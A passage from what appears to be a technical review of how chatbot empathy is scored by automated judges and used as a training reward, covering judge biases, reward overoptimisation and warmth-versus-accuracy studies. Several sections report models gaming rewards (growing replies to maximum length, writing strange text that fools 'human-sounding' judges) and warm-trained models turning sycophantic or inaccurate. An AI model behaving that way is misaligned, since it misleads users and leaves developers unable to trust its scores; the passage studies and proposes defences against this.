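This scorer rewards length and stock sympathy, and its score hardly depends on whether the reply refers to what happened to the user. Its scores could still closely match human judgements of ordinary replies, as long as the replies that mention specific details also tend to be longer and to open with sympathy. They would stop matching if a chatbot learned to write long, sympathetic replies that could be sent to anyone.

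Both the scorer and people gave higher empathy scores for agreeing with the false claim, so comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the mistake. The developer could recognize it only because they had decided in advance that agreeing with a falsehood shouldn't raise an empathy score.

The label affected people's ratings but not the scorer's. Ignoring the label is a fault if the developer wants to predict how users will react to a chatbot they know is a chatbot, but the scorer does better than people if the developer wants to judge the text alone.

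#### Pitfalls

Testing one message is not enough, because any single edit may have an unusual effect. If the change in score varies between messages with a standard deviation of 0.7, the average over 50 messages is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. An average change of 0.4 would then be clear, but one of 0.1 could be due to chance.

It's also hard to change only one feature of a reply. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of biases in language-model judges, warns that padding a reply tests the effect of the filler's quality as well as of length. It partly addresses this by adding pairs in which the shorter reply is a cut version of the longer one.

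If the judge compares two replies directly, their order can affect the verdict. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. If the judge then prefers the other reply, the developer can count the comparison as a tie or ask a person to decide.

### HEART

Real judges seem to overrate stock sympathy, as the invented scorer does. The evidence comes from *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people's and models' replies to the same emotional-support conversations. Its authors work at three universities and at Hippocratic AI, whose own model, Polaris 4.0, is among those ranked.

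The team took 280 conversations in which someone reveals distress or asks for help, and added 20 in which a model had rewritten that person's messages to be hostile. Three people and 16 models each wrote the next reply in one to three sentences. This limit should remove much of the length difference that complicates Ayers and colleagues' results.

For each pair of replies, five people then chose the one that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families did the same task using a rubric with five dimensions: whether a reply sounds human, acknowledges feelings, responds to the details, moves the conversation forward and stays within the supporter's role.

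| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 79.5% |
| Models with people, all 1,125 comparisons | 78.7% |
| Models with people, ambiguous pairs | 61.3% |
| Models with people, hostile conversations | 76% |
| Models with one another | 85.9% |

The models' 78.7% was probably easier to reach than the people's 79.5%, because the paper's methods compare the models with the majority of the human raters. If any two people agree on 79.5% of pairs, one more person should match the majority on roughly 80% to 88%, depending on whether the disagreements are concentrated in a few pairs or spread over all of them.

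The 61.3% is not as bad as it sounds, because it covers pairs on which the five people had no clear consensus and the models' verdicts were mixed too. When five people split three to two, only 60% of them match the majority. *HEART* gives no human figure for these pairs, so it doesn't show that models judge them worse than people do.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative. When the models differed from people, they tended to favour warm replies that weren't tied to the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." Random errors would not lean one way. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so a developer would need pairs like B and C, or A and D, to measure the effect in a particular judge.

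This kind of bias matters for rankings because systems differ in how much stock sympathy they use. The models in the benchmark relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used a wider range of strategies. With hostile users, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to keep reassuring. Agreement between models and people fell only slightly in these conversations, but there were only 20 of them, too few to measure such a change. The leaderboard puts GPT-5 first and Polaris 4.0 a close second, with the best human replies ninth of 18 entries. Nobody has shown how much of that order would stay the same if the judges gave no credit for generic warmth.

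#### Three judges are not three opinions

A panel of several judges can cancel out one judge's biases only if the judges make different mistakes. *HEART*'s figures suggest that they often make the same ones.

If each model matches people on 78.7% of pairs and the models err independently, two models should agree with each other on about 66% of pairs (0.787² + 0.213²). They actually agreed on 85.9%, and all three agreed on 78.8%. If these figures describe the same pairs, all three models must have disagreed with people on at least 7% of them, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent. So even when all three models agreed with each other, they would have contradicted people on at least 9% of those pairs, and possibly on as many as 18%.

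Noise in the human ratings will account for some of the cases where all three models look wrong at once, because people's choice on a pair is sometimes down to chance. Whatever the cause, agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters would be.

### Biases that people share

Human ratings can expose an automated judge's bias only if people don't share it. People and automated judges differ on formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five automated judges chose replies with formatting such as headings and bullet points over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. The human figure is rough because the sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people don't share most of the judges' preference for formatting.

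Generic warmth may be a harder case. People in the *HEART* study preferred the models' replies in 46.8% of comparisons and the human replies in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. *HEART* suggests that raters respond to the models' consistent politeness and fluency, which may not help the person in distress. If so, a scorer that rewards those qualities will agree well with those raters. Similarly, a scorer that misses endorsement will agree with lay readers who also miss it.

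The developer needs a different reference, because more raters of the same kind won't solve this. It could be trained raters with a written definition, or a rule fixed in advance, as with the false claim about quotas.

### The stated author

People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions and both sets of answers. They had 1,454 people each rate one answer for empathy from 1 to 5, and randomly told them that either a physician or a chatbot had written it.

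| Real author | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The text changed ratings by about 1.0 point and the label by about 0.3. The label shifted ratings of both kinds of answer by a similar amount, so it wouldn't change which scored higher if both had the same label. It could matter a great deal when a developer compares two good systems and raters know that only one is a person. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because, after the team excluded people who failed its checks, 978 people told "physician" remained but only 476 told "chatbot".

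Ruben and colleagues also had trained coders look for differences between the chatbot's answers and the physicians'. The chatbot's answers contained more validation, reassurance and signs of listening. The largest difference was that the physicians' answers seemed rushed, which again may be largely due to length.

Other experiments have found the same label effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human", and the label "human + AI" lowered ratings just as much. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, every reply came from an AI, but those labelled as human still got higher ratings. The difference was smaller when readers suspected that the person had used AI to edit the replies.

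Hiding the author may not prevent this. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise correctly identified between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers. Raters in a supposedly blind study may therefore mark down text that sounds like a chatbot, and a scorer fitted to their ratings could do the same.

Labels can also affect language-model judges' scores, though not uniformly. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which isn't about empathy, had judges score identical texts under different authors' names. Claude scored texts 0.28 points higher on average when they carried a rival company's label, while Gemini scored them 0.18 points lower. The effect also varied by text, and Claude's increase was 0.77 points for one of them. A developer should therefore test the effect of labels on many texts, and remove names before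 scoring if the author isn't meant to affect the score.

### Self-preference

Removing the label won't stop a judge from favouring replies in its own style. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, for this self-preference. Each model wrote 156 short speeches telling a patient about a diagnosis, then rated both models' speeches for empathy from 1 to 3.

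The scores from the two judges, GPT-4o and Claude, correlated at less than 0.5, so the choice of judge changed which speeches looked most empathetic. Both judges rated GPT-4o's speeches above Claude's on affective empathy, meaning shared feeling and warmth. The paper describes this as GPT-4o inflating its own scores and Claude deflating its own, but the simplest explanation is that GPT-4o's speeches were warmer.

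Four members of the team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. GPT-4o's scores were significantly higher than theirs, and Claude's were not. This doesn't establish self-preference either, because GPT-4o gave higher scores than Claude to both sets of speeches, by about 0.3 points. It may simply be lenient. To separate the two, people would have had to rate Claude's speeches as well. A developer with human ratings of both sets can calculate

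self-preference = (judge − people, on the judge's own replies) − (judge − people, on other models' replies)

Suppose a judge gives its own replies an average of 4.6 and other models' replies 4.2, while people give them 4.1 and 3.9. The judge scores its own replies 0.5 points higher than people do and the others 0.3 points higher, so its self-preference is 0.2 points. The other 0.2 points of the gap between its scores also appear in the human ratings. If human ratings aren't available, a developer can follow *HEART* and never use a judge to score replies from its own family of models.

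### Whether the message called for empathy

A reply can also get a low empathy score because the question didn't call for empathy. If someone asks whether to take a tablet with food, "Yes, with breakfast" is a good answer. Adding an opening such as "I understand how worrying this must be" would raise the score without making the answer better, and it might annoy the person. The longer version does express more sympathy, so the higher score is accurate as a measure of sympathy but not of quality.

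Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, tried to identify such messages before anyone replies. Their framework is used to judge whether a patient's message calls for an emotional reaction or an interpretation, two of EPITOME's three mechanisms. For example, serious symptoms call for an emotional reaction, and distressing uncertainty about one's health calls for an interpretation. Routine, hypothetical and purely factual questions usually need neither.

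Two annotators in Pakistan, neither with medical training, labelled whether 1,296 messages called for empathy. They disagreed about emotional reactions on 24% of the messages (kappa 0.52) and about interpretations on 31% (kappa 0.40). Deciding whether a message calls for empathy is therefore about as subjective as rating empathy.

GPT-4o matched the annotators on 81% to 83% of the 820 messages on which they agreed with each other. When it disagreed with them, it often saw a need for empathy that they hadn't. It marked 100 messages as needing an emotional reaction because of serious symptoms when the annotators hadn't. The paper's first author reviewed 25 of these and judged that GPT-4o was right about 10, such as complications after a liver transplant whose seriousness the annotators had missed. Another 4 were borderline. In the remaining 11, GPT-4o reacted to vivid but minor symptoms, such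 as a numb lip after dental work.

Another 45 mismatches concerned the emotional impact of symptoms or the patient's circumstances. In at least three-quarters of these, GPT-4o had treated physical discomfort as emotional distress. Randhawa and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Western training data. There were only two annotators, so it could also reflect their personal standards. In either case, if a judge detects distress that patients don't feel, it may mark down a plain answer that suited them.

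A developer can handle this by sorting the test messages before scoring any replies. Empathy scores then count only for messages that call for empathy, and unneeded sympathy counts as a fault for the rest. A classifier can do some of the sorting. One that the team trained on the annotators' labels was right on 92% of messages for emotional reactions and 87% for interpretations, compared with about half for always answering "needed". But the test used only messages on which both annotators had agreed. Where people disagree about whether a message calls for empathy, the developer could accept either kind of reply or leave the message out of the average.

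## Using a score as a training reward

A scorer that overrates stock sympathy does limited harm in a benchmark, but training a chatbot to raise that score will make it produce more stock sympathy. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that, in monetary policy, statistical relationships that had held for years broke down once policymakers tried to base policy on them.

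A training score can diverge from what people think of the replies for two reasons. Random error in the score makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in the score. If the scorer wrongly rewards some features, quality can fall while the score rises.

### Picking the highest of several noisy scores

The simplest way to use a score is to generate several replies to the same message and keep the one that scores highest, either to send or to train on. Suppose the score and the true quality of the replies are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average reply. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A reply's expected quality is 0.6 times its score, so the chosen reply is on average 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations better than the average reply. The remaining 0.71 is scoring error that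 happened to favour that reply.

| Replies to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Choosing from more replies widens the gap, but quality still rises in every row. This effect alone never makes a chatbot worse on average, although with 16 replies to choose from, the chosen one will be worse than the average reply about one time in nine.

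The correlation in this calculation applies to one chatbot's replies to one message, but published correlations usually cover more varied material. On MentalAlign-70k, the judges' empathy ratings of single replies correlated at about 0.5 with the experts', but those replies came from counsellors and models that differed greatly in warmth. The correlation is probably lower among replies from one chatbot. If it were 0.2, picking the highest-scoring of 16 replies would improve quality by only 0.35 standard deviations.

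### Training on what the scorer wrongly rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. After thousands of steps, the model can write replies unlike any the developer used to validate the scorer. Suppose a scorer adds 0.4 points for every sentence of reassurance, while people welcome one or two and then tire of them. The figures in this example are invented.

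| Sentences of reassurance | Change in score | Change in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 4 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| 6 | +2.4 | −1.8 |

Suppose ordinary replies contain at most two sentences of reassurance, and a validation study finds that the scorer ranks them as people do. Training on the score can still push the model to write six sentences of reassurance, which gets the highest score even though people would prefer none. Collecting more ratings of ordinary replies wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them contains enough reassurance to annoy anyone.

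Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, peaked and fell. When the team picked the best of n replies, this curve fitted the stand-in's score:

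gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Picking the best of 16 replies raises d to only about 1.35. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve and can raise d much further. Larger reward models and those trained on more labels reached higher peaks.

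The stand-in was a model, and the tasks were general instructions rather than emotional support. The curves are a reason to expect a peak, but they don't show where it will be for an empathy score.

### Classifiers as rewards

Researchers used politeness and empathy classifiers as rewards well before today's chatbots. In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Niu and Bansal trained a politeness classifier on the Stanford Politeness Corpus and rewarded a dialogue model in proportion to the classifier's score. The model also kept learning to predict real replies, which discouraged it from producing polite nonsense. In an independent test, human raters with no connection to the reward rated the model's replies as more polite, with no loss of dialogue quality.

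*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, a system that edits a peer supporter's reply to make it more empathetic. Its training reward combined the increase in the EPITOME classifier's score with terms for qualities such as fluency and relevance to the original post. The automatic test of empathy used the same kind of classifier, so it was not independent of the reward, but people who compared its edits with others also preferred PARTNER's.

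In a later test, this kind of reward brought little benefit beyond tone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, used it as a baseline when training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On EQ-Bench3, where language models judge responses to difficult social scenarios, the model's warmth score rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, while its overall score went from 60.1 to 59.7 out of 100.

### A simulated user as the reward

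A classifier that rates a single reply doesn't measure what happens next in the conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes its reward from a simulated user. A language model plays a person with a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the model estimates how the person would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns and stops early if the simulated user reaches the goal or the score drops to zero. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

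After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on this reward, its score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time. The share of conversations that ended with a very low emotion score fell from 76% to 9%.

The benchmark score is the simulated user's final emotion. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the same model supplied the reward and the test score, and the headline result involves no human judges. Wang and colleagues call RLVER's reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in emotion through explicit reasoning. A developer can read that reasoning, but it doesn't establish that a real person would have felt the same. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with established psychological measures. That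 correlation may not hold once a model has been trained on the scores, just as the scorer in the reassurance example matched people only on ordinary replies.

The analysis of what the model learned has the same weakness. Replies that praised the user or showed deeper empathy became more common during training and were increasingly followed by a rise in the emotion score. A simulated user too easily pleased by praise would have produced the same result. The trained model scored 59.6 instead of 79.2 with a stricter simulated user, though some drop is expected when the user is harder to please.

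*PERM* includes a more independent test, EQ-Bench3, on which RLVER's released model scored 61.8 and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.1. The best of eight runs of the untrained model scored 61.6, so most of that 1.7-point lead could be luck. This shows that a gain of 66 points on the training simulator can come with almost none on another measure of emotional intelligence. It doesn't prove that RLVER failed to improve emotional support, because EQ-Bench3 covers different situations and has its own model judges.

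### Accurate judges that training still exploited

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the start-up NatureSelect, gives an unusually detailed account of rewards going wrong. The team trained a companion chatbot based on Qwen3-32B, using one model to judge empathy and another to judge whether a reply sounded human.

The empathy judge reads the conversation, infers what the user needs, and compares the chatbot's reply with a middling reference reply. The chatbot earns a point only if its reply is better. The team tested the judge on pairs of replies with a known preference. The familiar pairs came from the same annotators as the training data, and the unfamiliar pairs contained replies from another model, Kimi K2.

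| Judge | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without training | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Echo-N1's empathy judge | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| WorldPM | 98.0% | 78.3% |

The first three judges had to choose correctly in both orders of the pair, so guessing would score only 25%. WorldPM, a reward model that the team trained on the same preferences, scores each reply separately, so order can't affect its choice and guessing would score 50%. This makes its figures look somewhat better than they should compared with those of the other three.

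The fall in the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 69.0% matters because each training update changes how the chatbot writes, and its replies may become less like those the judge learned from. The 69.0% figure is therefore probably a better guide to the judge's accuracy during training.

#### Length

WorldPM did well on both sets of pairs, but it failed as a reward. Within a few training steps, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length, whatever their content. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the training pairs, in which the preferred reply was usually the longer one. Length had helped WorldPM pick the preferred reply on the test pairs, but once the chatbot could choose how much to write, it could easily raise its reward by writing more. With Echo-N1's own empathy judge, the reward rose steadily and replies did not grow to the maximum length. That run also included the reward for sounding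 human, which may have helped.

#### Sounding human

The reward for sounding human also failed at first. When the team used general models as judges, the chatbot earned higher and higher rewards for writing strange text. The team collected these replies to test whether a judge could recognise them as exploits. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12.5% of them right, GPT-5 28.1% and a Claude Sonnet model 32.3%.

A judge can recognise nearly all past exploits and still be open to a new one. The team then trained two judges. One saw only the reply and judged 90.6% of past exploits correctly, while the other also saw the conversation and judged only 31.3% correctly. But only the second judge was usable. When the team used the first as a reward, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that weren't logically consistent.

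#### Removing a reward term

The team also used reinforcement learning to train the empathy judge. Its reward for choosing the right reply was multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of its reasoning. When the team removed the reasoning score, the reward quickly reached its ceiling and performance on held-out examples then declined. The team read the outputs and found that the model was exploiting stylistic quirks and that its logic was fragile. When the reward included the reasoning score, performance kept improving.

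*Echo-N1* presents this as evidence about empathetic responses, but it measures performance with the metric it uses for judges, so the experiment seems to be about training the judge rather than the chatbot. In either case, a model rewarded only for its final answer can learn to reach that answer from superficial clues.

#### Who judged the result

Echo-N1, the finished chatbot, succeeded in 14 of 30 long simulated conversations, while the original Qwen3-32B succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these conversations. It had also written the reference replies that the chatbot had to beat and the graded replies used to train the empathy judge, so any preference specific to Gemini could have affected both the training and the result. A panel of four models, including Gemini, scored the original model at 52 points and Echo-N1 at 75. The panel is somewhat more independent than Gemini alone,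 but the paper's main text reports no human ratings of Echo-N1.

Gemini's assessments also showed that Echo-N1 made progress mainly by helping simulated users see their situation differently. Its results for emotional resonance tended to stay negative, which is odd for a chatbot trained on an empathy reward.

### Several judges at once

PERM's reward is meant to stop a chatbot from doing well on one aspect of empathy while neglecting the others. Before it replies, the model writes a short analysis of the user's feelings. GPT-4o-mini then gives three scores, for how well the analysis understands the user, how well the reply expresses empathy, and how the user would probably receive it. A fourth score, from the viewpoint of a bystander, covers matters such as clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery. With every score on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

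empathy = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

reward = empathy − 0.5 × (1 − bystander)

The first formula is a harmonic mean, so a single low score reduces the result sharply. A reply that scores 0.9 for understanding and expression but 0.3 for reception has an ordinary average of 0.70 and a harmonic mean of 0.54. With a bystander score of 0.8, its reward is 0.44.

The trained model scored 66.6 on EQ-Bench3, compared with 60.1 for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 62.3 for the same model trained on a general-purpose reward. The benchmark is separate from the reward, but its judges rate similar qualities, such as warmth and demonstrated empathy.

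Wang and colleagues also had 68 people compare PERM's replies with others blind, which is stronger evidence than another model's score. The table shows how often people found PERM's reply more empathetic than the other one. The figures are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

| Source of the messages | Against the original model | Against the general-purpose reward |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues, also the source of the training data | 62.5% | 50.0% |
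| EQ-Bench3 | 68.8% | 66.7% |

People preferred PERM to the original model on both sets. But on messages like those used in training, they found it no more empathetic than a model trained on a reward not designed for empathy. The paper's abstract gives a 70% preference for PERM, higher than any of these four figures.

### Empathy up, factual recall down

PERM's tests focus on emotional intelligence and conversation, so they can't show what else the training changed. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported training a model with the PERM recipe and testing it more widely. They used the released code and data and the same original model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a different small model, GLM-4-9B, as the reward judge. The table gives some of the results.

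| Test | What it measures | Items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounselBench | Empathy of counselling replies, from 1 to 5 | 367 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 500 | 35% | 29% |
| MASK | Not contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | 125 | 26% | 20% |
| Sycophancy | Not adopting the user's opinion | 900 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 87% | 87% |
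| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 61% | 63% |

Empathy scores rose even though the prompt in these tests told the model to avoid emotional language. GPT-4o, which was not the reward judge, scored the counselling replies. Its scores had agreed well with human ratings of older replies (a weighted kappa of 0.76), but nobody reports checking whether they also agree on the trained model's replies.

The losses are less certain than they appear in the table. On MASK, a six-point drop is seven or eight fewer honest answers out of 125, which could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, it is about 30 fewer correct answers out of 500, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. TriviaQA also requires answers to match a reference almost exactly, so a model that had started adding friendlier wording could lose points even if its answers were still factually correct.

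Shi and colleagues tested one model in one configuration, with a single training run, and describe the experiment as preliminary. They did not do a comparison run with a reward unrelated to empathy, so the losses may come from this kind of further training in general. Better-controlled experiments have tested whether fine-tuning on warm examples causes similar losses.

Still, the result is a reason to test more than mathematics, programming and following instructions. RLVER's trained model lost little in these three abilities, and Shi and colleagues' model lost nothing in mathematics. A developer who tested only those abilities would have missed any damage to factual recall or honesty.

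### Safeguards

#### A separate evaluator

The contrast between RLVER's two results is the best argument for testing a trained model with an evaluator other than its reward. That evaluator should use a different rubric and come from a different family of models. Even then, it may share the reward's biases, since the three judges in *HEART* agreed with one another more than with people.

As with choosing a judge's prompt, the final test should use messages that played no part in choosing among saved versions of the model.

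#### Fresh human ratings during training

Human ratings collected before training can't reveal a fault that appears only in the trained model's replies. A developer can have people compare the current model's replies with the original model's at regular intervals, using messages not used in training. If the reward is still rising but people no longer prefer the newer replies, training has probably passed the point where people liked the replies most.

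A hundred independent comparisons are enough to estimate a preference rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 are enough to estimate it to within about 5. Some of the ratings should come from trained raters, because lay readers often don't notice when a reply endorses the user's suspicions.

The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. It comes from Gao and colleagues' curves, the drop in the Echo-N1 judge's accuracy on unfamiliar replies, and the exploits that Zhang and colleagues found by reading their chatbot's output. Adding those exploits to the scorer's training data is worthwhile, but new ones can still appear.

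#### Length control

Shi and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word) beyond 768, so a reply of 868 tokens lost 0.1. This stops replies from growing extremely long, but a comforting reply could still go from 50 words to 500 without any penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tried two other changes with WorldPM. Scoring each reply against a reference reply delayed the runaway growth from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Giving a pass or fail instead of a graded score also delayed it. Neither change removed the cause, which was that the better reply in the training pairs was usually longer. A developer could address this by choosing pairs so that the better reply is the shorter one about half the time.

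Plotting reply length alongside the reward also helps. In RLVER's best run, replies were at first shorter than in the comparison run, and grew only after the emotion scores were already higher. This is good evidence that length didn't drive the gain, though it can't rule out other shortcuts such as praise.

#### Limits on drift from the original model

Developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

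training reward = score − β × KL divergence

A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, which limits both exploits and improvement. Shi and colleagues used a β of 0.01, and factual recall still fell. They tried only that value, so their run can't show whether a larger β would have prevented the loss.

Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for drifting from the original worked much like stopping the training early. At the same distance from the original, models trained with the penalty scored no higher on the stand-in for human judgement than models trained without it. A developer therefore still needs human ratings to decide how far to let the model drift.

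#### Combined rewards

A second reward can penalise what the first one encourages. When Wang and colleagues removed the bystander score from PERM, warmth on EQ-Bench3 rose from 12.7 to 13.1 and demonstrated empathy from 14.3 to 14.6, but practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5 and the overall score from 66.6 to 64.9. We would expect this if the bystander score had been limiting exaggerated warmth. The evidence is modest, because the untrained model's eight runs suggest that overall scores vary by about a point from run to run.

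Shi and colleagues also included the bystander score in their run, but factual recall still fell. The score's rubric mentions accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against, and the training messages were emotional and rarely called for a checkable fact.

Shi and colleagues suggest testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together. One way would be to add emotional messages with known answers to the training data and multiply the two scores, as Zhang and colleagues did with scores for answers and reasoning. Adding the scores instead would let extra warmth make up for a false statement. With multiplication, a sympathetic reply to the person who failed the driving test would score zero if it agreed that examiners have a quota to fill.

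## Checking whether training for warmth costs accuracy

An empathy scorer can give full marks to a false reply. If training makes a chatbot warmer but less accurate, the empathy score will show only the gain in warmth. Two research teams have tested whether training for warmth reduces accuracy. Both found that accuracy often fell, but they disagree about whether warmth was the cause.

### Five models trained on warm examples

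In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at the University of Oxford started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT. The requests included factual questions, creative writing and code. The team instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the facts unchanged, and checked 50 of the rewrites.

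The team then trained GPT-4o and four open models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B) with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. "8B" means that a model has 8 billion parameters.

To check that the models had become warmer, the team used SocioT Warmth to score their replies to 1,500 new messages. The scores rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the team tested the versions trained for two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. Without those ratings the evidence would be weak, because SocioT Warmth often disagrees with people and tends to favour short replies, and the warm models' answers in the main tests were 16% shorter than the originals'.

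The accuracy tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models wrote open-ended answers, and GPT-4o marked them. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 96% of the time.

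The warm models' error rates were higher on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. When asked whether Hitler had died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents in support.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports in its abstract that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points. However, the average increase was 7.4 points. The preprint lists results for each model in 18 conditions, which combine different kinds of personal context with the presence or absence of a false belief. The increase reached 10 points in only about a third of these results, mostly for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The table shows four of the conditions.

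| Model | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | +0.3 | +13.0 | +5.2 | +15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | +15.1 | +9.2 | +13.4 | +13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | +9.7 | +20.8 | +13.2 | +27.5 |
| Llama-70B | +4.8 | +11.5 | +4.5 | +10.2 |
| GPT-4o | +4.1 | +2.3 | +6.8 | +6.9 |

These figures are percentage-point increases over the original model under the same condition, averaged over the four sets of questions. GPT-4o, the strongest model, had a modest loss in accuracy.

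### Sad users and false beliefs

The team created the "sad user" condition by adding a statement such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to each question. This widened the average gap between warm and original models from 7.4 points to 11.9. The gap did not change significantly when users expressed anger, happiness or closeness to the chatbot, and it narrowed when they expressed admiration for the chatbot.

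The effect of sadness varied between models, which the average does not show. Sadness widened the gap for Llama-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. A developer should therefore test their own model with sad users rather than assume it will do worse.

Some prompts tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, by having the user suggest a wrong answer along with the question. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' on these prompts. Sycophancy doesn't explain all of that gap, because the warm models' error rate was also about 7 points higher when users stated no belief.

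Qwen-32B's results with sad users show how to separate a warm model's lower accuracy in general from a greater tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Suggesting a wrong answer raised the original model's error rate from 18.4% to 23.2%, an increase of 4.8 points, and the warm model's from 39.3% to 50.7%, an increase of 11.5. The warm model's increase was 6.7 points larger, so it was more easily led. With the wrong suggestion, the warm model's error rate was 27.5 points higher than the original's, but 20.8 points of that gap were already there when the user suggested nothing.

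### The cold control

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on the mathematics test GSM8K and on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), though Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. These standard tests alone would not have revealed most of the damage. Differences in answer length explained little of the damage.

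The most important check was to train Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style. To produce this training data, GPT-4o removed the reassurance and personal language from the warm replies, leaving direct, emotionally neutral ones. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', depending on the model and condition. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

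### Imitation and Goodhart's law

In the warmth study, the models learned to imitate warm text, and no score served as a reward. The team used SocioT Warmth only to measure the result and decide when to stop. Because training had no opportunity to exploit the scorer's faults, the study does not demonstrate Goodhart's law.

The study shows that a warmth score can rise while accuracy falls. A developer who picked the warmest version of each model would have picked a less accurate one. The result also matters for developers who filter training data by empathy score, because a model trained on the highest-scoring replies is also imitating warm text. Reinforcement learning on an empathy score might harm accuracy more than imitation does, or less, and the single run by Shi and colleagues isn't enough to tell which.

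### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi and colleagues argue in the same October 2026 paper that fine-tuning, rather than warmth, causes most of the accuracy loss. ShareGPT conversations differ from the short factual questions in the tests, so training on them could make a model worse at those questions regardless of the replies' tone.

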